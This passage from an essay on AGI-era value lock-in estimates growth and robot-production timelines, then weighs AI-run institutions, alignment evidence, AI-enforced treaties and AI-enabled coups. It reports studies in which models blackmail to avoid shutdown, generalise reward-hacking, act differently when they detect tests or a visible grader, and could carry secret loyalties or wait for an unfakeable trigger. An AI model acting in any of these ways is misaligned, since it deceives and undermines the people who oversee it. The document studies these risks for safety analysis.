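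Training also causes delays, since a large run can take three months or more. Companies could partly avoid this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that workarounds for slow training and costly experiments could allow the feedback loop to run away. These limits therefore need not prevent a runaway loop, but companies may still fail to overcome them. Data could also run short. AI can learn from its own attempts at mathematics or programming, where a computer can quickly check the results, but feedback in biology is slower and more expensive.

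### A century of research in a decade

Most lock-in mechanisms also need progress outside AI. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They start from the fact that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year when they wrote. They get that figure by multiplying the yearly growth in computing power available for running AI (about 2.5 times) by the yearly growth in the amount of work AI could do with a given amount of computing power (about tenfold).

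AI's growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it. But suppose AI and human researchers each contribute one unit of effort in a given year. If both trends continue, the total rises from 2 units to about 26 a year later and about 626 the year after that. AI's effort would grow a hundredfold in 17 months. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much, according to Chan and colleagues.

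A hundred times as much research effort produces less than a hundred times as much progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easier discoveries first. The growth in AI effort would also slow eventually. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other resources. They expect AI to most speed up fields that depend mainly on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

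This difference between fields greatly affects when a technology becomes feasible. Suppose that in 2026 a treatment for ageing is 60 years of research away at the present pace, and so would arrive in 2086. If AGI arrived in 2030 and made all the remaining research ten times faster, the treatment would arrive in 2036. But if half of the remaining time consisted of trials that nobody could speed up, it would not arrive until 2061. So even if fields on average made a century of progress in a decade, some technologies would take longer than a decade to arrive.

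### The three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is very rapid growth in physical production that begins once machines can build more machines with little human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that it would start after the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a trained AI system almost at once, but it has to build each robot separately. Davidson and Hadshar, who call their study a rough research note, divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

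At first, AI would direct human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise each of them, while other systems planned whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better advice could double output per worker and that better management could triple the output of firms. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which they round to ten. Their estimate is optimistic in some respects. The best firms may owe part of their advantage to better equipment or locations, which other firms cannot get from advice, and a tenfold rise in output would require much more energy and material. Even if the estimate is right, the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

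Robots would then take over physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two rough methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double with today's physical technology. Each year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their machines and buildings, so using all of that output to build more would double the stock in two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself, which is five months for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. Building new factories so quickly would be expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but savings on human design and management lower it to about one.

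The doublings would also get faster as manufacturers gained experience. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. The world would then have 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

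The final stage would be nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines could build a wide range of structures. Smaller things can generally copy themselves faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. These examples show that such speeds are physically possible, even for organisms with brains, but they don't establish whether engineers could make an equally fast machine that can rebuild a whole economy, or how long inventing one would take.

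### What industrial data suggest

Binder made a more detailed estimate for robot factories, using American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He treats the economy as a collection of machines that make one another. In a simple version, $100 worth of machines produces another $70 worth each year, after replacing those that wear out. If all the new machines are immediately used to make more, the stock doubles in about a year. If people consume half of the output, doubling takes about two years. Binder does the same calculation for all 402 industries at once, with robots and computer chips replacing workers.

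By this estimate, a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year using the production methods of 2017. With construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years. If half of output were reinvested, it would take 20 months, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years. Binder's follow-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, estimates four to eight months if manufacturers adapt their methods to cheap robot labour. Today's economy can't grow like this because there would be nobody to operate extra machines, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

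These rates all apply to an economy that has already been reorganised for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* points out that the United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to reorganise this way immediately. Binder expects total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

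Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour, because workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it. This assumes that people can retrain and move easily, and it covers only shortages of workers, though equipment can run short too. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* thought a fairly fast industrial explosion likely, but suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be especially hard to double every year.

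Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most, as Binder acknowledges. Even on Metaculus, a small group of 35 forecasters expects the world economy to grow only 7.4% a year five years after AGI, a rate that would double it in just under ten years. Binder's calculation gives faster growth partly because it counts physical output, and a huge increase in machines could add much less to GDP if their prices collapsed. The forecasters may also expect laws, delays and human preferences to prevent the fastest possible growth, and Binder's calculation does not rule that out.

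Robot production has been growing much more slowly than Binder's automated economy would. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that yearly production has doubled about every three years on average. Production of humanoid robots has doubled every six months, but reached only about 16,000 in 2025. Production of industrial robot arms, which is much better established, takes about eight years to double.

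These figures describe factories that people build and run, so they do not contradict Binder, but they show how much robot production still has to grow. Denain and Rivière also looked at wartime surges in government demand for particular products, and estimate that a similar surge could cut the doubling time for established kinds of robots to 10–16 months. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Existing suppliers of precision gears could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 looks clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even ten million robots a year would replace only a small part of it at first. The estimates leave out robots that build other robots, which could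 speed up production once enough of them were in use.

### From doubling times to dates

Small differences in doubling time become enormous over a couple of decades.

| Doubling time | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024 times | about 1 million times |
| 2 years | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 3 years | 10 times | 102 times |

Output could not grow a million-fold on Earth if each unit of output kept using about as much energy as it does today. Sunlight reaches the planet at roughly 8,000 times the rate at which people now use energy. If energy use grew in step with output, it would match all of that sunlight after 13 doublings, which would take 13 years if output doubled every year and 39 years if it doubled every three years. By then, production would have to become far more energy-efficient, grow more slowly or move into space.

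The date of AGI and the doubling time both affect when industry reaches a given size. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, output first doubles over four years, and it then doubles every year. Output would reach 10 times its 2030 level in 2036 and 1,000 times that level in 2043. If each later doubling took three years instead, the dates would be 2041 and 2061. Delaying AGI to 2050 would push every date back by 20 years. The date of AGI therefore matters much more than the doubling time for a tenfold increase, but the two matter about equally for a thousandfold increase. Lock-in mechanisms that need only advanced AI and a modest number of robots could therefore become feasible decades before those that need an industrial base 1,000 times larger than today's.

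## Could AI-run institutions hold values fixed, and how soon?

AI-run institutions could be among the first lock-in mechanisms to become feasible, because they do not need a vastly larger economy. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would let people build institutions in which AI systems do all the essential work and share the institution's goals. They think such institutions could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years. The founders would have to record their values in enough detail to cover new cases and copy that record without error. They would also have to build AI systems that act on those values, keep the systems loyal as they learn, and protect the institution from disasters and enemies.

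### Storing values in minds

Writing is a poor way to preserve values when circumstances change. The Bible gives too little detail for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies create. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Finnveden and colleagues expect purpose-built AI to arrive sooner than emulations and to be easier to control. Copies of an emulated person might come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness, and their values would drift as other people's do. A purpose-built system could spend a long time discussing borderline cases with the institution's founders before they stored it.

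MacAskill's Forethought essay on path dependence describes how a government or alliance that dominates the world could use AI to enforce a constitution. The dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. It would then either let the AGI run the country or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places in case an accident destroyed one, and would reload the original from time to time to check that the systems doing the daily work still had the goals they started with. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A single country could do the same at home, though it could enforce its values only where it held power.

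Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution with such a constitution could allow change from a few sources its founders approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and resist change from all others.

### Copying without error

Suppose Norland, the invented country from earlier, stores its AI judge as ten trillion bits on hardware so bad that each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping every year. Once a year, a computer compares all the copies, takes the majority value for each bit and corrects any copy that disagrees. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if the same bit has flipped in at least two of them. For any given bit, the chance of this each year is 3p²(1−p) + p³, where p is the chance of a flip, or about 0.03%.

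| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit in a given year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |
| 29 | 1 in 15 billion trillion |

Each extra pair of copies makes errors roughly 30 times rarer. With 29 copies, the chance that even one of the ten trillion bits goes wrong in a million years is about 1 in 1,500. This reliability depends on the yearly repairs. If nobody corrected the copies for a century, about 43% of the bits in each would be wrong, and a majority vote among all 29 would get nearly a quarter of the bits wrong.

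The same method protects computation. An institution can break a long calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. If each machine had a 1% chance of getting a part wrong, a calculation a million times as long would need only about ten more machines for each part to be as reliable. Real computers make far fewer errors than this, and error-correcting codes need much less duplication.

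These calculations assume that errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread its copies across the world. Finnveden and colleagues point out that accidents this large are rare and easy to notice, so the institution could replace the lost copies before it lost the others. A faulty update sent to every site at once would be harder to survive. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that such an update would ruin every copy, the judge would have only an even chance of lasting 6,900 years, however many copies it had.

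### Why perfect copies can still change their values

Error correction makes sure that a computer runs its program correctly, but it doesn't prevent value drift if running correctly changes the system's values. An AI system that governs a country has to keep learning, and new facts and skills could shift its values if they work like human values. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, with no separate list of goals that stays the same as a person learns. If all 29 copies of the system changed in the same way, they would still match, so the yearly comparison would not detect the change.

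The concepts behind a value can also change. Suppose Norland's creed requires the state to protect every Norlander, and two centuries later some citizens exist as brain emulations with thousands of copies each. The judge has to decide whether each copy counts as a Norlander, a question the founders may never have considered. Finnveden and colleagues accept that whether a change is drift or a proper response to new information depends on the original goal.

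AI systems' values need not drift for all the reasons human values do. People's values change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes were useful to their ancestors. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals could try to leave these tendencies out. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies for any drift that remains.

The institution could consult the original by starting a fresh copy of the stored judge and telling it only what it needed to know about the case. A fresh copy has had no time to drift, but the briefing might still sway it, so the institution could start several copies and give each the evidence in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, the institution would know that something irrelevant was affecting them. The institution could frequently reset systems that did routine work to an earlier state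 it had tested. Systems that needed long experience could work under supervisors that had been less exposed to whatever might have changed those systems.

Majority voting among independent judges can remove random drift. If each judge has a 10% chance of deciding a case wrongly, a majority of nine is wrong in about one case in 1,100. But voting makes errors more likely when most judges are vulnerable to the same argument. If an argument has a 60% chance of misleading each judge, it misleads a majority of nine 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

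The institution could protect itself against arguments like that by halting inquiry. It could train simple AI systems to recognise a troublesome idea and keep it from other AI systems, or it could stop investigating philosophy altogether. At the extreme, it could also stop technological progress so that no new cases arose, but if it stopped too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Halting inquiry also suits some values much better than others, because a society that valued open inquiry would have to give up part of what it wanted to preserve. If societies that kept inquiring all came to hold the same values, as some philosophers expect, only those that refused to inquire could lock in different ones.

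Some of these measures would be cruel if the AI systems had feelings. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that an unscrupulous government might use them anyway.

### Disasters, enemies and the limits of confidence

Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. An institution that faced only this risk would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI-run institution to survive such disasters much better than humans would. Diseases would not infect its staff, and nuclear power or stored energy would keep it running through the years of darkness that can follow an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption. To last for billions of years, it would eventually have to settle other solar systems.

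When considering human enemies, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and leave open how it got there. If AI systems did all its essential work, nobody could bring it down by going on strike or refusing orders. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and to prevent that, the institution could in the most extreme case assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. The price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest rate, watching one person would cost about $2,400 a year after two decades. At the fastest rate, it would cost less than $300 a year after one decade.

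Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to go this far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are less sure about cybersecurity, since a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

They call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid", but are somewhat less certain that loyal AI systems can be built and kept loyal. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. On balance, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid.

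They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and would bring unpredictable physical events and perhaps encounters with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society that stable is more likely than not to be possible. Overall, they give at least a 20% chance that it is possible, which is separate from the chance that anyone will build one.

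### What current AI systems show about alignment

The least certain part of the argument depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Current systems provide some evidence about alignment, but they are not yet AGI and nobody has tested them over periods close to a century.

Developers can already give AI systems quite different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explained the models' intended values before training them on examples of behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two models learned the same preferences about cheese. One was first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and it took pro-American positions on policy. The other's documents attributed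 them to a concern for affordability, and it favoured accessible art and fashion. This supports the claim that people could lock in a wide variety of values. It also shows that the same visible behaviour can hide different values, which might lead to different decisions in a new situation.

The evidence is mixed on whether training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic's Claude faces a fictional temptation, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older version, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

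The most useful training consisted of conversations, quite unlike the tests, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on these conversations also brought misbehaviour down to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples. The resulting model did better on a broader audit too, whereas training on imitations of the tests mostly improved the test scores. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

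Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some kinds of training generalize well but that an obvious kind does not. They studied smaller, older models, and did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

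Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model whose bad behaviour depended on context. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved as well as the ordinary version and refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded, and made the grader easy to see, they could get it to do things it had refused. An AI judge with the same weakness could follow Norland's creed for centuries, then abandon it the first time a case resembled training tasks that had rewarded different behaviour.

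An economic model helps explain why this is hard to rule out. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) considers a trainer who can prescribe an agent's actions in some situations but not others. The agent adjusts its preferences to fit its training, while giving some weight to its old ones, and then follows the new preferences wherever it has had no training. More flexible preferences are better for the trainer if the trainer knows which preferences the agent could end up with and full alignment is among them. Otherwise flexibility can do harm. If the agent could end up with any preferences at all, the trainer gains nothing by counting on good behaviour to spread to untrained situations, and does best to choose the training for each situation without regard to its effect on others. A government that wanted to fix its values for a million years would therefore need to know a good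 deal about how its AI systems form preferences.

Values also have to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their methods lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being, and it improved on 44 of 53 other tests. Harmful training afterwards eroded these traits less than it otherwise would have, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Li and colleagues have not tested whether the values their method teaches last through reinforcement learning.

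### How reliable would the systems have to be?

Suppose Norland's AI judge faces one serious temptation a year and gives in 1% of the time, the rate that Kutasov and colleagues reached in their best experiments. If giving in once were enough to end the creed, the creed would have a 50% chance of lasting 69 years. A 50% chance of lasting a million years would require a rate about 14,000 times lower. Seven judges deciding by majority vote would be enough to achieve this, provided that they failed independently. But judges with the same training would tend to give in to the same temptations. Norland could train its judges in different ways, but it would then have to align several kinds of AI system.

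The institution would also need a way to detect disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing AI systems in simulated crises. The testers would be at least as capable as the systems they test, so they could spot and remove any clue that a crisis was fake. But some situations cannot be faked. A disloyal system could wait to act against the institution until it saw the factors of a huge number that no tester was able to factorise.

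Experience so far suggests that realistic tests are hard to make. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, and that tests which looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can behave differently, and sometimes worse, when they recognise a test. Models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings less in tests than in comparable real use. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models.

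Developers could avoid some of these problems if they could read a model's thoughts directly, which is the aim of interpretability research. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to describe another's internal state in words, and a third to reconstruct that state from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the original information. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the description to be faithful or complete.

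Meanwhile, reading what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how AI models work, but has shifted to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The shift may well be sensible, but a permanent institution would need something closer to full understanding.

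### What has to come after AGI

Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that lasting institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI existed, since developing AI with the right stabilising features could take longer. Nor do they think that superintelligence is necessary. Even AI that was well below human level in some areas might be enough. At least three things would have to be in place:

- Reliable alignment. The founders would need AI systems that keep the intended values in situations that nobody foresaw.
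- Interpretability. They would need a way to check those values that a disloyal system could not fool.
- Automated enforcement. AI systems and robots would have to take over the work of soldiers, police and officials, along with the power supplies and factories that they depend on.

The alignment problem could be easier for these founders than for today's AI companies. They would need to align only human-level systems, and values close to their own might be good enough. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI, which would let it use safe methods even if they were slow and expensive. A government in an arms race would not have this advantage, because its rivals could overtake it while it checked its systems.

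AI-run institutions could hold values fixed only once the slowest requirement is met. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, robots can replace a country's police and army by 2034, alignment is good enough by 2036, and interpretability is good enough to check that alignment reliably by 2040. Lock-in would then become feasible in 2040. If AI research halved the ten-year wait for interpretability, the date would move to 2036, and faster progress on interpretability would not move it further because alignment would still take until then. Policing the whole world would take far more robots than policing a small country, which might need only tens of thousands, a tiny share of what the robot industry could make each year by 2030 if demand surged.

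AI has already begun to speed up alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and kept the ones that worked. These improved scores on the chosen tests for all ten failures without making the models less capable. The trade-press article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* points out that success on ten specific tests does not show that the models would behave well outside them. AI can work fastest on problems where a test gives a quick score, but the founders of a permanent institution would care most about failures that have no test yet.

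AI could also speed up the testing by simulating the four million failure-free years that history is too short to provide. If AI systems ran at 100 times human speed, 40,000 copies could together accumulate that much experience in one calendar year. But copies of the same system might all share a flaw, and each would have experienced only a century, so the test could miss anything that takes longer than that to develop. The simulation would also have to include the inventions and arguments of the next million years, which nobody can know in advance.

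An institution that could last for a century or two might therefore become feasible within a few years of AGI, if alignment went well and the robots were available. There is much less reason to expect that anyone could soon build one known to be stable for a million years, although founders might build one that happened to be that stable without being able to prove it.

### What if alignment fails?

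Researchers disagree about how hard alignment will be as AI grows more capable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about the alignment of future systems.

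If alignment proved impossible, or if nobody solved it in time, founders could not use AI to lock in the values they chose. Finnveden and colleagues argue that humanity would probably still not have an open future. If people kept building more numerous and more capable AI systems without learning to control them, misaligned systems would probably end up ruling the world, and human values would lose their influence, perhaps permanently.

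This reply is persuasive if alignment fails badly and development continues. It is weaker if alignment only partly succeeds, which is roughly the situation today. AI systems might be loyal enough for people to stay in charge and correct the systems' mistakes, but too unreliable to preserve a constitution for a million years. People might also stop building more powerful systems. Finnveden and colleagues do not discuss whether misaligned AI systems could form stable institutions of their own. If they could not, an AI takeover would still have lasting effects, but it might not fix any particular set of values.

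### Treaties that enforce themselves

AI could also hold an agreement in place without a single ruler. Two countries often fail to reach bargains that would benefit both because neither can trust the other, or its next government, to keep them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, then give those systems the power to enforce it. In MacAskill's Forethought essay, two countries agree that all their military and police AIs will uphold a treaty between them. Both could gain by avoiding war and economic conflict, even if they did not want the treaty to last forever.

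Each side would have to verify what the other had built. Suppose Norland and a neighbour each declare 10,000 military robots, and Norland has secretly made 100 of its robots loyal to its government instead of the treaty. If inspectors could read a robot's goals reliably, checking 300 at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one disloyal robot. But interpretability would help only with the robots they were allowed to see. Inspectors would also need to make sure that Norland had no undeclared robots or hidden factories and did not replace the software after the inspection.

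A treaty is therefore likely to become feasible later than an AI-enforced constitution within one country. A government can examine its own AI systems freely, while inspectors from a rival country have to work around military secrets. A treaty could also take longer to set up, because the two sides would have to negotiate terms and then refit their armed forces at about the same pace, so that neither was left exposed. However, a treaty could be set up without any one power first dominating the world.

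How long the treaty lasted would depend partly on outsiders, since a third country that grew strong enough could defeat both sides. Even a permanent treaty would fix only what it covered. If Norland and its neighbour agreed never to invade each other, their border might stay the same for thousands of years, but each could still change its creed.

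## How quickly could one group gain lasting dominance?

An AI-run institution could hold values fixed only where its founders were in charge. The date of a global lock-in therefore depends partly on how soon one group could dominate a large country or the world. A group might seize power at home by using AI to do work that people would refuse to do. Or a country's economy might grow until all others were tiny by comparison. Either could lead to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world if it chooses.

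### Seizing power without supporters

People who seize a government still need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson discusses a report he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could change this. He gives the example of military rulers in Ghana who handed power back to a more democratic government after discontent spread through society. They could not run the country well without the cooperation of people who disliked them. If AI could do those people's work, rulers could ignore their discontent.

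Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson is more worried about executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. A leader who tries this today has to keep a broad coalition together, usually with an ideology that justifies each step. American soldiers would be especially hard to win over, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

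Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and so side with whoever they think will win. A minority can therefore seize power if the majority does nothing. The same could be true of an automated army, so building most military robots to stay out of constitutional crises would not be a sufficient safeguard.

Davidson and colleagues focus on three risk factors:

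- Singular loyalty. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey one leader instead of the law. Davidson thinks that current American law might allow the military to program its robots to follow the president's instructions.
- Secret loyalty. Someone involved in building an AI system could give it a hidden allegiance that its users do not detect.
- Exclusive access. A group might have much better AI than the courts, legislators and parties that oppose it, and use it to outmanoeuvre them.

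Exclusive access could become dangerous well before AGI, because AI would only have to be very good at a few things, such as political strategy or hacking. Secret loyalty does not require full AGI either, but the system would have to be capable enough to act on its hidden allegiance when it mattered, and trusted with something important. Singular loyalty could also begin early in the armed forces, since a military robot need not do every human job. But a ruler who wanted to ignore officials and workers as well as soldiers would need something close to full AGI and enough robots to do the physical work.

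A coup would also require AI systems to stay loyal only for months or years, whereas permanent value lock-in would require them to stay loyal for millennia, which is a much harder alignment problem. Seizing power could therefore become feasible years before anyone could reliably lock in how that power is used.

The time needed to set up a coup would depend mainly on how quickly armed forces and governments replaced people with machines. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. Judging by Denain and Rivière's estimates, the world could probably make at least that many humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged, but armies usually take years to buy and adopt new equipment. A small country could change over sooner. During the changeover, legislators could still decide whom the machines should obey and let independent inspectors check them. The coup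 itself might then take only days, because most of the set-up would already be done. That set-up might have looked like ordinary modernisation.

### How faster growth widens a lead

A coup gives a group control of only one country. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could then dominate the others economically without attacking them or breaking international rules.

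Ordinary exponential growth would not let one group gain lasting dominance. If two economies grow by 3% a year and one starts out twice as large, it will stay twice as large. But in an industrial explosion, machines would build more machines, and the growth rate might rise as an economy got larger. The larger economy would then grow faster than the smaller one, and its lead would widen.

Suppose each economy's output Y follows the equation dY/dt = aY^1.5, where a is a constant. The growth rate is a√Y, so an economy four times as large has twice the growth rate. The solution is Y(t) = 1/(1/√Y₀ − at/2)², where Y₀ is the starting size. If the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, their sizes change as follows.

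| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.5/a | 4.8 | 1.8 | 73% |
| 1/a | 23 | 4 | 85% |
| 1.2/a | 87 | 6.3 | 93% |
| 1.3/a | 307 | 8.2 | 97% |

If the follower's economy initially grew by 10% a year, the leader's would grow by about 14%, and the leader's share would reach 97% after 13 years. If the follower started at 3%, this would take 43 years. Most of the change comes near the end, when the leader's growth is so fast that, in the 13-year case, its output doubles in less than five months. The formula gives the leader infinite output shortly afterwards, so it can describe only a limited period. The argument also fails if most economists are right that AGI will not accelerate growth much.

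### Trade, copying and retaliation

The simple model treats each country as if it grew alone. If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they could outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country would first need more than half of world output. Davidson considers this plausible for whichever country leads in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

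A bloc might hesitate to outgrow everyone else because some of its members could later be outgrown in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any region from breaking away.

No country is self-sufficient, and a sudden end to trade would be expensive. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. But if output fell to a third and then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. Davidson thinks a determined government might accept this loss, gradually separate from its trading partners, or use its strong position to negotiate a better deal.

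Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the technological frontier can adopt technology without having to invent it, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. Davidson expects AI to spread inventions abroad even if the United States has a big lead. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, and American companies would compete to use them, so American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories. The first advanced robots, and the robots they built, would then be spread across many countries.

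Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A normal American government would struggle to organise this, since it would have to block profitable sales and exclude friendly democracies. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also succeed, because obedient AI would give it unusual control over the economy. Davidson is most unsure about how strongly technology would spread after AGI and how hard governments would try to stop it.

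Even a leader that prevented copying might not stay ahead forever. Growth would slow once there was little left to invent, and the laggards would then catch up. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to claim new resources, most plausibly in space, while it was still ahead.

Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, which could stop the process much earlier. In the 13-year example, the leader would have only 85% of the two countries' output after ten years, so its rival would have had a decade to notice the trend and react. Economic dominance also doesn't guarantee military dominance. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack. A country that expected to be powerless later would have a reason to threaten war while its threats still worked.

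A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines one that briefly has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's assets doubled every month, they would reach $512 trillion in nine months. At Davidson's estimate of about one doubling a year after AGI, they would reach only $1.7 trillion in that time. He later added that an intelligence explosion might produce technology good enough to make the faster rate more plausible, but the company's own government would still have strong reasons to intervene.

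### How large are current leads?

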